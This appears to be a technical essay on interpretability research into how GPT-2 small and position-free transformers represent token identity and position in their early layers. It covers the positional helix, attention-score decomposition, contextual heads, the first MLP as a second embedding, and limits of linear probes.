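Neighboring positions have very similar embeddings, so a small component of the token embedding e along the curve of position embeddings is enough to shift a linear probe's estimate by a step or two. When trained on the sum of the two embeddings, the probe should therefore distinguish position 300 from 600 more reliably than from 301.

Yedidia observed that the helix frays at the earliest positions, and that leaving out the first 100 removes the fraying and greatly improves the three-dimensional fit. The model seems to space the earliest positions further apart and to use other directions for them, which should make them easier to distinguish. Position 0 is such an outlier that he omitted it from the plots. Position 1,023 is also an outlier, which he could not explain. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, which found a helix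 in an even smaller network, reports that the last position is near the origin and suggests that its embedding may matter less because no later token attends to it.

According to the post on the two-layer model, position presumably forms a helix because this makes relative movement simple, with going back three tokens requiring about the same rotation and shift from any starting point. A straight line would also make relative movement simple. But someone in the discussion under Yedidia's post suggested that a long line would need some very long vectors, and that LayerNorm would remove much of the difference between points on it, whereas a curled-up line stays close to the origin. This is plausible, but nobody there tested it.

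Learned positional embeddings don't always form a clear helix. Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, four trained by OpenAI and five by Stanford, and saw the helix clearly in all but OpenAI's largest. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes a high-dimensional helix in GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. But *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) compares the similarities between positions across several model families and reports mixed results. In OPT, a family of models with learned positions, the version with 350 million parameters has a periodic pattern like GPT-2's, while the versions with 125 million and with over a billion do not. Models with GPT-2's architecture that were trained on Python code or on neuroscience articles have different patterns. GELU-4L also learns its positional embeddings,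 but we would have to check whether they form a helix.

### How separate the two subspaces are

A compact set of positions helps a token probe only if the tokens differ mainly along other directions. This is true in GPT-2 small. In reply to a question about his post, Yedidia plotted the token embeddings in the three dimensions of the helix and found that they have only small components there.

Singular value decomposition gives a fuller comparison of the two tables by ranking directions by how much of each table's total squared length lies along them. In GPT-2 small, about 30 directions capture the positional table very well, while the token table spreads over many more. Those 30 directions are mostly among the ones where the token table has the least squared length, so they contain little information that a token probe could use.

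The separation is not complete, because the main position directions overlap slightly with some of the directions that the token table uses most. Part of this overlap may be harmless, because the token table's top direction is almost exactly the direction of the average token embedding, which is unusually large on the coordinates where position is strongest. A component that all tokens share cancels in the difference between two token embeddings, e_u − e_v, so it cannot make one token look like another, and it only adds a constant to a position probe's output. Any overlap in the directions along which tokens differ would still cause interference.

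*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the highest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any positional embedding is 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. Even that value comes from a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that the model hardly saw in training.

To apply this to the lookup condition, suppose for simplicity that all the vectors have the same length L and that the cosine similarity between position and token vectors stays between −0.15 and 0.15. Then p·(e_u − e_v) is at most 0.30 L², while the right side is L² times one minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens. Lookup therefore picks the true token over any other token whose similarity to it is below 0.7. This is a worst-case guarantee, and most positions will interfere much less, but it suggests looking for errors among tokens with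 nearly the same embedding. Candidates include a word with and without its leading space, and the odd strings from web pages and other machine-readable text that crowd together in GPT-2 small's embedding space, apparently because they were of little use to the model.

LayerNorm adds a complication for anyone who probes the normalized copy of the vector instead of the raw stream. Dividing by the standard deviation amounts to dividing by the vector's length, up to a fixed factor, once the mean is zero. The token's contribution then depends on how long p is. As Gibson points out, near-perpendicular embeddings make this simple to estimate, because

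`|e + p| ≈ √(|e|² + |p|²)`

If the token embedding e has length 3 and the position embedding p is perpendicular to it with length 4, their sum has length 5, and normalizing the sum to length 1 leaves the token part with length 0.6. If p has length 10, the token part has length only 0.29. The probe's constants don't shrink with the token part, so a threshold that suits one position can be wrong for another. Past the first 100 positions, the lengths of GPT-2's position embeddings vary only moderately, and Gibson suggests that this helps the model keep token and position apart. A probe on normalized vectors is most likely to make errors at position 0, whose embedding is much longer than the rest.

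### Position on single coordinates

In GPT-2 small, the leading directions of the positional table concentrate on roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates. On most of the others, the positional embedding hardly changes from one position to the next. Elhage and colleagues' argument that the residual stream has no privileged basis gave us no reason to expect this concentration.

The active coordinates fall into two main types when plotted against position. Some rise or fall almost linearly over the whole context. Others oscillate like a sine wave with a period of about 512 positions, half the context, and their phases are spread fairly evenly over the cycle. The linear coordinates give the helix its axis, and the oscillating ones give it about two turns. The waves consist of nearly straight sections, so they are closer to triangle waves than to sines, and some of the curves don't follow these patterns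 at all in the first ten or so positions. Many coordinates carry almost the same function.

Nobody seems to know for certain why training aligned position with the coordinates. One possible cause is LayerNorm, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, so the coordinates are not interchangeable. Another is dropout, which sets random coordinates of the embedding sum to zero during training. Storing the same function many times would protect against that.

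Because of this alignment, one can run a simple causal intervention by ranking the coordinates by how strongly they vary with position, zeroing chosen entries of the two embedding tables, and measuring the model's prediction loss. Zeroing all but the top 60 coordinates of the positional table barely changes the loss, so the positional values on the other 708 contribute little. Zeroing the token table on those same 60 coordinates raises the loss. With both changes, the tables share no nonzero coordinates, and the increase in loss is close to the sum of the two separate effects.

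Oddly, removing token entries from only the 30 or so most positional coordinates lowers the loss, probably because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The entries in those coordinates can help the model choose the next token at the output, but they interfere with position at the input. Editing only the input copy removes this interference without changing the output, which training couldn't do with a shared matrix. If this is right, the small overlap between token and position is partly a compromise between the two uses, and it raises the loss at the input.

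### A sparse autoencoder on the embedding sum

The measurements so far started from two known tables. A different test is whether a method given only the sum can detect that it has two parts. One such method is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a long list of learned directions, called features. A penalty during training makes it use only a few features at a time.

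One such autoencoder for GPT-2 small's embedding sum has 24,576 features. Because the sum has only two ingredients, we can feed it every combination of token and position and see what each feature responds to. If the features respect the construction, the activation of feature i should have the form

`f_i(e + p) = g_i(e) + h_i(p)`

with one of the two terms always zero. That is almost exactly what happens: features respond to tokens or to positions, and hardly any respond to both.

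One can find the positional features by averaging each feature's activation over all tokens at each position and taking the highest average as its score. Only about 50 features score well, and each forms a bump over a range of positions. Before the autoencoder cuts off negative values, the activation is close to a sine wave, but only one crest rises above zero within the training range. Each of the first few positions has at least one feature of its own, while later positions share features. This agrees with the wider spacing of early positions in the table.

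The count of 50 positional features depends on the autoencoder's size and training, so it doesn't measure how many positional properties GPT-2 small has. Neighboring positions have similar embeddings, and the sparsity penalty discourages a separate feature for each. Each feature is easy to describe on its own, but a list of them leaves out how their directions are arranged, and that arrangement is what makes the positions a helix.

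This autoencoder was also trained on texts of only 128 tokens, so its positional features cover an eighth of the context, mostly the part where the helix is irregular. Beyond position 128, positional features fire as if the token were much nearer the start, token features become unreliable, and the reconstruction is worse than a random vector of similar length. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" also fires on the word piece "leep" late in a text. The token embeddings are the same at position 200 as at position 20, so the cause must be positional directions that the autoencoder never learned to discount. A linear token probe trained only on short texts could fail for the same reason.

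The clean division into token and position features is encouraging for the method, but here the two parts were simply added and the correct answer was known in advance. There is no reason to expect the division to persist after attention and the MLP have mixed them.

### What a probe can establish at this point

The embedding sum contains token identity and position by construction, so a high probe score for either doesn't show what GPT-2 has computed. A low score indicates a problem with the probe, such as too few training examples for rare tokens, or embeddings that lie too close together to tell apart.

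The score is still useful as a baseline for every later layer. Unlike a lookup table based on the current token, it also includes what a probe can predict from position. For example, a probe for whether a token is in the first sentence of a text will often be right just because the token's position is low.

A linear probe can only add a token part and a position part, so the baseline can miss properties that depend on how the two combine. Suppose a property holds for token a only in the first half of the context and for token b only in the second half. Token and position together determine the answer, but a linear probe can't classify both tokens correctly in both halves, which is the XOR problem again. The first MLP could combine token and position and make the property linearly decodable without using the surrounding text. To rule that out, the comparison needs a nonlinear predictor that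 receives the current token and its position, or only the token in models that add no positional embedding.

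## What does the first layer add to the stream?

In GPT-2 small, the first layer adds the outputs of 12 attention heads and one MLP to the embedding sum. Because the embedding sum depends only on a token and its position, we can work out much of what this layer adds directly from the weights.

### Four terms in the attention score

A head scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of a query and a key. Both are linear functions of the stream, so we can merge the two matrices (and the division by √64) into one matrix M. The score that position i gives to position j is then x(i)·M x(j). If we write each vector as a token part e plus a position part p and multiply out, we get

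`s(i,j) = e_i·M e_j + e_i·M p_j + p_i·M e_j + p_i·M p_j`

| Term | What it compares | What it allows a head to do, for example |
|---|---|---|
| token-token | the two tokens | attend from "iens" to " sap" |
| token-position | the current token and an earlier position | attend further back from a comma |
| position-token | the current position and an earlier token | favor names late in a text |
| position-position | the two positions | attend to the previous token |

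LayerNorm slightly complicates this split. The heads receive a normalized copy of each vector. Most of the normalization is linear, so M can absorb it, but the division by the standard deviation σ depends jointly on the token and the position. All four terms are therefore divided by σ_i·σ_j. They still add up to the exact score, but the token-token term now changes slightly with position. In GPT-2 small, σ mostly stays between 0.15 and 0.175, so treating it as a constant gives an error of at most about 8% per vector.

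Position 0 is different because its embedding is so long. Kamoda and colleagues show that the position part of its score is negative before normalization. Dividing by an unusually large σ brings it close to zero, which is high compared with the other scores. Heads can therefore attend strongly to the first token whatever it is, although nearby tokens may score higher in longer texts.

GPT-2 also adds constants to its queries and keys. The constant in the key changes every position's score by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. The constant in the query adds two more terms to each score, one that depends only on the earlier token and the other only on that token's position.

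### Nearby and related tokens

These six terms let Kamoda and colleagues study GPT-2 small's first layer without running the model on any text. They fixed the current token and computed the token-token term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. For "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens in head 7 were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the highest-scoring tokens in the same head were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

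They then checked, for every current token, how well this ranking agreed with the frequency of each pair in web text. On their measure (AUROC), 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means no relation. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Heads 1 and 5 scored 0.40 and 0.29, probably because they mainly attend to earlier copies of the current token, and words rarely occur twice in a row.

The position terms favor nearby tokens. In the heads that Kamoda and colleagues plot, the term that depends only on the earlier position rises steadily through the text. Since the causal mask hides everything after the current token, the highest values belong to the tokens just before it. The position-position term oscillates, but it is also high for close positions, and the softmax almost removes the oscillation. On real text at position 500, head 7's attention favored nearby tokens, as the position terms predict.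 Head 1 instead attended mostly to the current token, because its token-token term is largest for identical tokens and outweighs the position terms.

Kamoda and colleagues also removed each term in turn, and found that the two terms that mix token and position affected the attention weights less than the others did. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for attention-only transformers trained on artificial tasks, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying the token after it. If the first layer's scores start out comparing only tokens with tokens and positions with positions, gradient descent keeps them that way. Musat and colleagues have only experimental evidence that training from other starting points produces the same pattern.

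This analysis explains how the first layer finds the pieces of a split word, but not how the model avoids merging neighbors that are already complete words. Kamoda and colleagues list that question as future work.

### The stream after attention

The scores determine the attention weights A, and the rest of the head determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate operations. For head h, we can merge the value and output matrices into one matrix C_h, which is the same for every token. Leaving out constants and the division by σ, the stream after the first attention block is

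`x(i) = e_i + p_i + Σ A_h(i,j) · C_h (e_j + p_j), over all heads h and all j ≤ i`

The original sum is still in the stream, and the heads have added weighted, transformed copies of earlier tokens and their positions. They have also added copies of the current token, since each position can attend to itself.

The information a linear probe can recover from these copies depends on the attention weights. Suppose there are three tokens, a, b and c, with orthogonal embeddings, and c is the current token. One head copies them onto three coordinates of its own, one per token. It gives c a weight of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 between a and b. We can ignore the position copies for now.

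| How the head divides the 0.7 | Output for "a b c" | Output for "b a c" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to the previous token, 0.1 to the one before it | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
| 0.35 to each | (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) |
| 0.6 to a and 0.1 to b, wherever they stand | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

In the first row, a probe can read the previous token because only that token's coordinate is above 0.5. The vector also determines the token two places back, but no linear probe on this head's output can identify that token in every case. A probe that detects "a" two places back has to score "a b c" above "b a c", so it must give b's coordinate a larger weight than a's. But it also has to score "a a c", with output (0.7, 0, 0.3), above "b a c", which requires a larger weight on a's coordinate than on b's. Adding a second head with different weights would let a linear probe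 identify the token.

In the second row, the output shows which tokens occurred and how often, but not in what order, so it is a bag of words. The output in the third row also loses the order, because the weights, though unequal, depend on the tokens and not on their positions.

The position copies can restore the order in the third row, because the head mainly copies position 0 if a comes first and position 1 if a comes second. In the second row, the position copies are the same for both orders, so they don't help. A trained model would hardly ever give two tokens exactly equal weights, and by the injectivity theorem the order almost surely leaves some trace in the vector, but that trace may be much too small for a linear probe to use.

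Real copies also interfere with each other. Each head passes its copies through only 64 dimensions, so the copies of 50,257 tokens can't all be at right angles. Random vectors of length 1 are a rough model of the copies, and their cosine similarities are typically around 0.125 in either direction. If a head spreads its attention evenly over five tokens, a probe for one of them picks up interference from the other four that is about 0.25 times the signal. With 50 tokens, the interference is about 0.88 times the signal.

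Six heads that copied the same 50 tokens in different ways would have 384 dimensions between them, which would lower the interference to about 0.36. That is low enough to tell whether a particular word occurred, but not to list all the words that did, because more than a hundred absent vocabulary items would by chance score as high as a word that occurred.

A broad property is easier to probe for. A probe can detect French without recovering any single word, because 50 French words can each raise the score a little.

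### Heads that average over the last 50 tokens

Half of the heads in GPT-2 small's first layer seem to average in this way. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product. For a fixed current token, if we treat σ as constant, each attention weight therefore splits into a positional factor and a content factor:

`A(i,j) = pos(j) · f(token j) / Σ pos(k) · f(token k), over all k ≤ i`

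For example, suppose position alone would give three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the first token has a content factor of 4 and the others have 1, the products are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and the final weights are 0.5, 0.19 and 0.31.

The positional factor is the attention that the head would pay if every token in the text were the same. A post on this factor, *positional kernels of attention heads*, finds three types in GPT-2 small's first layer:

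| Positional pattern | Heads | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| local, mainly the last 5 tokens | 3, 4, 7 | joining neighboring tokens |
| slow decay, over about 50 tokens | 0, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | averaging over recent text |
| slow decay | 1 | finding recent copies of the current token |
| close to uniform | 5 | finding copies anywhere in the text |
| close to uniform | 11 | unclear |

The local patterns keep nearly the same shape as the current position moves, so the model represents a pair of tokens similarly wherever it occurs. A head can have high token affinity without attending locally. In Kamoda and colleagues' ranking of heads by token affinity, heads 11 and 6 came second and third, with 0.81 and 0.79, ahead of heads 4 and 3. But heads 11 and 6 spread their attention over many tokens, so they are less suited to joining two neighboring pieces. Head 7 is both local and strongly tuned to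 common pairs.

The six heads that average over recent text are called contextual heads. The denominator in their formula is a sum over many tokens, so it changes little within one kind of text, and we can treat it as a constant. Each earlier token then contributes a fixed vector, scaled only by its distance. Because the six heads have similar positional patterns, we can also add their vectors together and call the result u:

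`combined output at i ≈ Σ pos(j) · u(token j), over all j ≤ i`

This is a bag of words in which older words count for less. The formula is an approximation, and the analysis behind it fixes the current token as " the". Head 6 gives more weight to keywords and head 8 to common function words, so their denominators vary the most between texts. In the post's estimate, the resulting error for ordinary prose is at most 25% for these two heads and much smaller for the others.

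The formula can be tested on the first MLP, which reads the heads' output. From the weights, one can compute how much each vocabulary item would raise or lower the activation of each of the 3,072 neurons through the contextual heads. For about 100 neurons, at least one item had a large effect, and most of these neurons had top items from a recognizable topic, language or sentiment. For a neuron that fires on religious texts, the predicted activations were off by about 0.5 in either direction, but the prediction was usually right about whether the neuron fired.

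One of these neurons, number 704, separates British from American English. The texts that activate it most are price lists full of "£" signs, so automated methods that rely on top examples have mislabeled it as a neuron for money. A probe for currency could also confuse British English with currency if most of the training texts containing prices were British.

If the approximation holds, a linear probe should be able to detect a text's language or topic at `resid_mid_0`, before any MLP has acted.

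### The first MLP as a second embedding

Without its nonlinear function, an MLP's two matrices would collapse into a single linear map plus a constant, as Balogh (2026) points out in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. Apart from the effect of LayerNorm, a linear probe could then read nothing from the stream after the MLP that it couldn't already read before it.

The nonlinearity can add features for specific combinations of tokens, such as full names. Adam Driver and Will Smith are film actors, Adam Smith was an economist, and we assume that Will Driver is not a film actor. At the surname, the stream after attention contains the surname's embedding and a copy of the first name. This is the XOR problem again, so no linear probe for "is a film actor" can classify all four people correctly. Two neurons can solve it. One responds to "Adam" and " Driver", with a threshold high enough that it fires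 only when both are present, and the other does the same for Will Smith. In larger models, this merging of word pieces and names takes several layers.

The first MLP in GPT-2 small also seems to encode the current token a second time. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of the model, used sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer should be "Anna". Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference between the two names, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect, but knocking out all 11 of the others together did about as much damage as removing the first. Those 11 clearly matter too, but perhaps they can compensate for one another.

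*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on this task and on corrupted versions of it, and the first MLP remained the only one with a major effect of its own. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that the first MLP and the one in layer 9 are both highly important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", and suggests that the first acts as a "further embedding".

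Ablations like these show that later layers need the first MLP, but not why. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence from one later head, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. To do so, it has to match the prediction at the current position with a token at an earlier position.

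McDougall and colleagues tested the match from the weights alone. They used each token's "effective embedding" for the keys, which they got by passing the token through the first MLP by itself. They used the unembedding vectors, which represent predictions, for the queries. The query for a token scored highest with its own effective embedding for 95.72% of the vocabulary. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token that the head attended to was among the 10 tokens it suppressed most.

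The head apparently distinguishes a token that the model predicts from a token in the text, and it identifies the second by the form that the first MLP gives it. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head could have been just matching similar vectors, but the match was much worse with effective embeddings on both sides. McDougall and colleagues caution that this single-token set-up simplifies how the head works on real text.

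In some other models, the first MLP is equivalent to a second embedding table. Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 32 layers, runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer and adds no positional embedding to the stream. Its first MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding.

Balogh replaced the MLPs in several models, one at a time, with the best-fitting linear function. Replacing the first MLP in Pythia 2.8B raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by 513%, which adds about 2.6 bits per token to the loss. For layers 7 to 15, the increase in perplexity stayed below 4%. So the second table must differ from the first in ways that no linear map can reproduce.

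It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-2. Balogh calls the effect of replacing the first layer in GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) "catastrophic", but the experiments listed for that model don't include the first layer. In GPT-2 Large, where Balogh tested every layer, no replacement worsened performance by more than 3.7%. In the three smaller Pythia models, the layers whose replacement hurt performance most were also later ones.

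In GPT-2 Medium, the original embedding is already a minor part of the stream by the second layer's MLP. Balogh measured a length of about 3.1 for the token embedding and 6.3 for everything else in that MLP's input. Balogh calls this remainder contextual, but it also includes whatever the first MLP computed from the current token alone. A probe that recognizes the token at `resid_post_0` may therefore be using token information from the first MLP as well as the original embedding.

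### How much of the early stream comes from nearby tokens

To measure how much context the early layers add, researchers ran Pythia 2.8B on passages from the Pile, a large collection of texts, and then again with only the last few tokens before each measured token. At every layer, they compared the measured token's vectors from the two runs by cosine similarity. They first subtracted the average vector over all tokens, because a component that all tokens share would make any two vectors look alike.

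With the last five tokens, the similarity was high in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, leveled off, and rose slightly in the final layer. With only the current token and the marker that starts every text, the similarity was much lower, even right after the first layer. Pythia's first MLP can't receive information from other tokens, so this early difference must come from the first layer's attention heads.

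The similarity also depended on the type of token. Right after the first layer, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for most words and word pieces, lower for common words such as "the" and "of", and lowest for punctuation. This may be because the model has to join a word piece to its neighbors before it can do much else with it, while a comma's meaning is already clear.

The researchers concluded that early layers loosely specialize in local processing. A reader objected that the curves for different amounts of context fell in the same layers. On this view, the results show that nearby tokens matter more, but not that the model processes them first. The objection seems right for the range tested, which was up to ten tokens. The reader also suggested checking directly how far back each head attends. In GPT-2 small's first layer, three heads attend locally, seven have attention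 that decays over about 50 tokens, and two attend almost evenly over the whole text.

A linear probe may be able to read distant context even when the similarity is high. If distant tokens account for 1% of a vector's squared length, removing their contribution leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.995. But a probe can still read that 1% if it lies along a direction that nothing else uses.

### Crediting the first layer

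We can find out what the first layer adds about a property by training the same kind of probe on the same data at each of the three early measuring points and comparing the usable information.

A gain between `resid_pre_0` and `resid_mid_0` usually means that the heads moved information from other positions. It could also come from the heads' copies of the current token, because the weight of each copy varies and the probe might use that variation. Rerunning the model with random earlier tokens would distinguish the two, since any gain that remains can't come from the context. A gain between `resid_mid_0` and `resid_post_0` comes from the MLP's nonlinearity, and we need the baseline that uses only the token and its position to tell whether it involves context. Pythia has no point between attention and the MLP, so one has to add each output to the embedding separately.

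The comparison fails when the probe already does well at the start, because its accuracy then has little room to rise. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) found that linear probes on GPT-2 small can tell singular from plural early on and stay at their ceiling through all later layers. Yet when the study removed the parts of each component that compute this property, the model's performance dropped most for the first MLP.

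The gains also don't divide the credit fairly. Suppose that the four names from the actor example are equally common, that a head copies the first name to the surname without loss, and that the MLP has a neuron for each actor. Probes at the surname would then find these amounts of usable information:

| Measuring point | "Is a film actor" | "First name is Adam" |
|---|---|---|
| `resid_pre_0` | 0 bits | 0 bits |
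| `resid_mid_0` | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| `resid_post_0` | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The second probe shows that attention supplied the first name, which the MLP needed to identify the actors. The first probe does not detect this contribution, so its results alone would suggest that the MLP did all of this on its own.

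## How does position enter the stream when no positional embedding is added?

GPT-2 small adds a learned position vector to the stream, but many newer language models use rotary encoding, which adds no such vector. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Position affects their dot product only through the difference between the two angles, so a head's score depends on the original query and key and the distance between their positions. Some models, which we can call position-free, have no positional encoding at all.

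In both kinds of model, the stream starts as the token embedding alone. A position probe at that point can rely only on some tokens being more common near the start of a text. If position becomes much easier to read later, the model must have computed it. In a position-free model, the causal mask makes this possible because a token at position 500 can attend to many more tokens than one at position 5.

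### Counting with one attention head

Suppose that every text begins with a special marker, and count positions from 1, so that the token at position i can attend to exactly i tokens. One head gives each of them the same weight, 1/i. Its value is 1 for the marker and 0 for every other token, so its output is

`(1/i) · 1 + (1/i) · 0 + … + (1/i) · 0 = 1/i`

The output depends only on position, but it changes less and less as the text goes on:

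| Position | Output | Difference from the next position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A linear probe can use this number to answer coarse questions. For example, a token is among the first ten exactly when the number is above 0.095. The probe estimates the exact position poorly, because it can only model position as a linear function of 1/i. Over 1,024 positions, the best linear fit explains about 6% of the variance in position.

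A softmax probe with one class per position could in theory identify every position by finding the nearest match. But its margin between two positions is half the squared distance between their outputs, which is about 250,000 times smaller for positions 100 and 101 than for 4 and 5. Even slight interference from other parts of the stream would hide such a small difference. If a model relied on this head alone, we would expect a linear position probe to be accurate at the start of a text and increasingly imprecise after that.

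The MLP can convert 1/i into i. Its ReLU neurons can join the 1,024 points with straight segments, using about one neuron per corner. A probe with a single row of weights could then read the position directly.

### What one layer could do, and what training does

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) use such a head to prove that one layer is enough to recover absolute position. They choose the weights by hand. Every token embedding has a 1 in its first coordinate, and only the marker has a 1 in its second. The head's keys depend only on the first coordinate, so they are all the same and attention is even. Its values come from the second coordinate, so their average at position i is 1/i. The head writes this to the third coordinate, which the embeddings leave empty, and a wide enough MLP turns it into i. They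 also show that later layers could then compute distances. If the query at position i contains (1, −i) and the key at position j contains (j, 1), their dot product is j − i.

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find another solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models without positional encoding, each with 107 million parameters, on tasks such as copying and addition. The attention patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's relative encoding, which adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between tokens, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encoding. Because this comparison covers only attention patterns, it doesn't show how much information about absolute position the stream contained.

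The theorem also doesn't show how quickly training could produce such weights. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that there is a limit to how quickly position-free models can develop positional preferences in attention. At the start of training, the gradients that would create these preferences were far smaller than in rotary models, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

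### Position probes on a position-free model

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models without positional encodings, ranging from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They probed only the largest, which has 24 layers, on texts of 1,024 tokens. After each layer, they used a separate probe to classify each token into one of the 1,024 positions, and measured the average error. Random guessing would give an error of 341 positions, and always guessing the middle would give 256.

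Haviv and colleagues present the errors as curves, without stating individual values. The position-free model's error started at the level of random guessing, as it must if the first measurement was of the token embeddings. Position became readable within four layers. By the middle of the network, the error was about the same as in a model with learned positional embeddings and lower than in a model with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The error rose again in the last layers of all the models.

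These probes were small two-layer ReLU networks, not linear probes, so they could convert a number like 1/i into a position themselves. Their success therefore doesn't show that position was linearly decodable. Their predictions were more accurate early in a text than later, which fits the averaging-head example but would also fit other mechanisms that rely on averages.

A control experiment supports the idea that position information comes from the causal mask. Haviv and colleagues trained models without this mask to fill in missing words, so every token could attend to the whole text. Perplexity was 147.18 without positional encoding and 4.06 with learned positional embeddings. For left-to-right models with 1.3 billion parameters, which have a causal mask, the figures were nearly the same, at 13.10 without and 13.05 with.

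They also shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token, and the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on word order, but it may not use the absolute positions that the probes found. Shuffling separates words that belong together, so the loss would rise even if the model used only the order of nearby words.

### Nearby vectors resemble each other

Even without a marker, averaging makes a head's outputs depend on position. Suppose a head attends evenly to the current token and all earlier ones, and the vectors it copies are perpendicular and equal in length. The cosine similarity between its outputs at positions 4 and 5 is √(4/5), or 0.89, because they share four tokens. Positions 4 and 8 also share four tokens, but their similarity is only √(4/8), or 0.71. Nearby outputs are more alike because they have a larger fraction of their tokens in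 common.

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) looked for this pattern in models without positional embeddings that had 6 layers and 10.6 million parameters. They trained the models on four tasks, including addition and reversing a string of digits. For each token, they compared pairs of positions up to and including its own and counted how often the position nearer the token had the vector more similar to the token's, which would happen about 50% of the time by chance.

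| Model | Token embeddings | After the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47–49% | 97–99% | 99–100% |
| Trained | 48–58% | 80–95% | 76–85% |

The pattern therefore exists before training, though it depends on the random weights being small. With weights ten times the usual size, the score after the first layer was only 55%, presumably because attention concentrates on a few tokens instead of averaging.

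This pattern is a relation between vectors, but a probe usually receives one vector at a time. Zuo and colleagues compared three inputs for a position probe, a four-layer MLP: the whole vector, the variance of its coordinates, or its cosine similarity to the vector at the last position. They trained the probe on the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on 0 to 4, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing tokens.

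In untrained networks, the probe did well when given the similarity between vectors and worst when given the vector itself. The embeddings of new digits point in new directions, so the main clue to position left in a single vector is its length, which shrinks as the head averages over more tokens. A linear probe can't compute length. Position could be recovered by comparing vectors, but this is no evidence that a linear probe could read it from a single one. After training, from the second layer on, the whole vector was more informative than its variance. Training apparently added a more direct representation of position.

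Zuo and colleagues used inputs of at most a few dozen tokens, and the effect weakens with length. In the even-attention example, the vectors at positions 990 and 1,000 have a cosine similarity of 0.995. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in the first attention output of untrained models on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Late in the text, the vectors were so similar that most distances were impossible to tell apart.

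Sliding-window attention avoids this by letting each token attend only to the last w tokens. With a window of 64 and even weights, neighboring outputs share 63 of their 64 terms. The similarity at distance d is 1 − d/w up to the edge of the window, wherever the tokens are in the text. Dawes and colleagues trained models with 120 and 350 million parameters that alternate these layers with position-free layers that attend to the whole text. The similarity between nearby vectors grew stronger during training, and the position-free heads learned to attend more to recent tokens by using this similarity. These heads can therefore respond to distance without access to any token's absolute position.

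### Previous-token heads in GPT-2 small

Models that do have positional embeddings also compute position. GPT-2 small apparently doesn't need exact positional embeddings to find the previous token. If we average the rows of its positional table in groups of ten, so that ten neighboring positions share one embedding, the output hardly changes. Performance starts to break down only with groups of around 50 to 100. When asked to repeat " apple orange" with averaged embeddings, the model still gives " apple" or a variant over 99% probability as the first word, and " orange" gets over 99% when the words are swapped.

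Copying text in order depends partly on previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token before the current one. The clearest example in GPT-2 small is head 11 in layer 4. On average, it attends to the previous token about 100 times as much as to the next most attended distance. Averaging the positional table barely affects this head. But preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts the pattern, even with the table intact. The head must therefore use something that earlier attention wrote to the stream.

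We can isolate the positional part of the stream by giving the model the same token 1,024 times, recording the vectors at one layer, and subtracting their average. The choice of token makes very little difference. At layer 2, these vectors form a helix that lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the helix in the positional table, with angles of 8° to 10° between the two spaces. But the curves are quite different, so a position probe trained on the embedding sum may be wrong at layer 2.

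Head 2 in layer 2 uses this computed position indirectly. Around the current token, its scores rise with position, which by itself would favor the current token. But the head also gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one. With made-up numbers:

| Token | Score from position | Penalty for matching | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two before | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| previous | 4 | 0 | 4 |
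| current | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| next | 6 | 0 | removed by the mask |

The previous token receives the most attention, although the head does not identify its exact position. If the previous and current tokens are the same, the penalty applies to both and the method fails.

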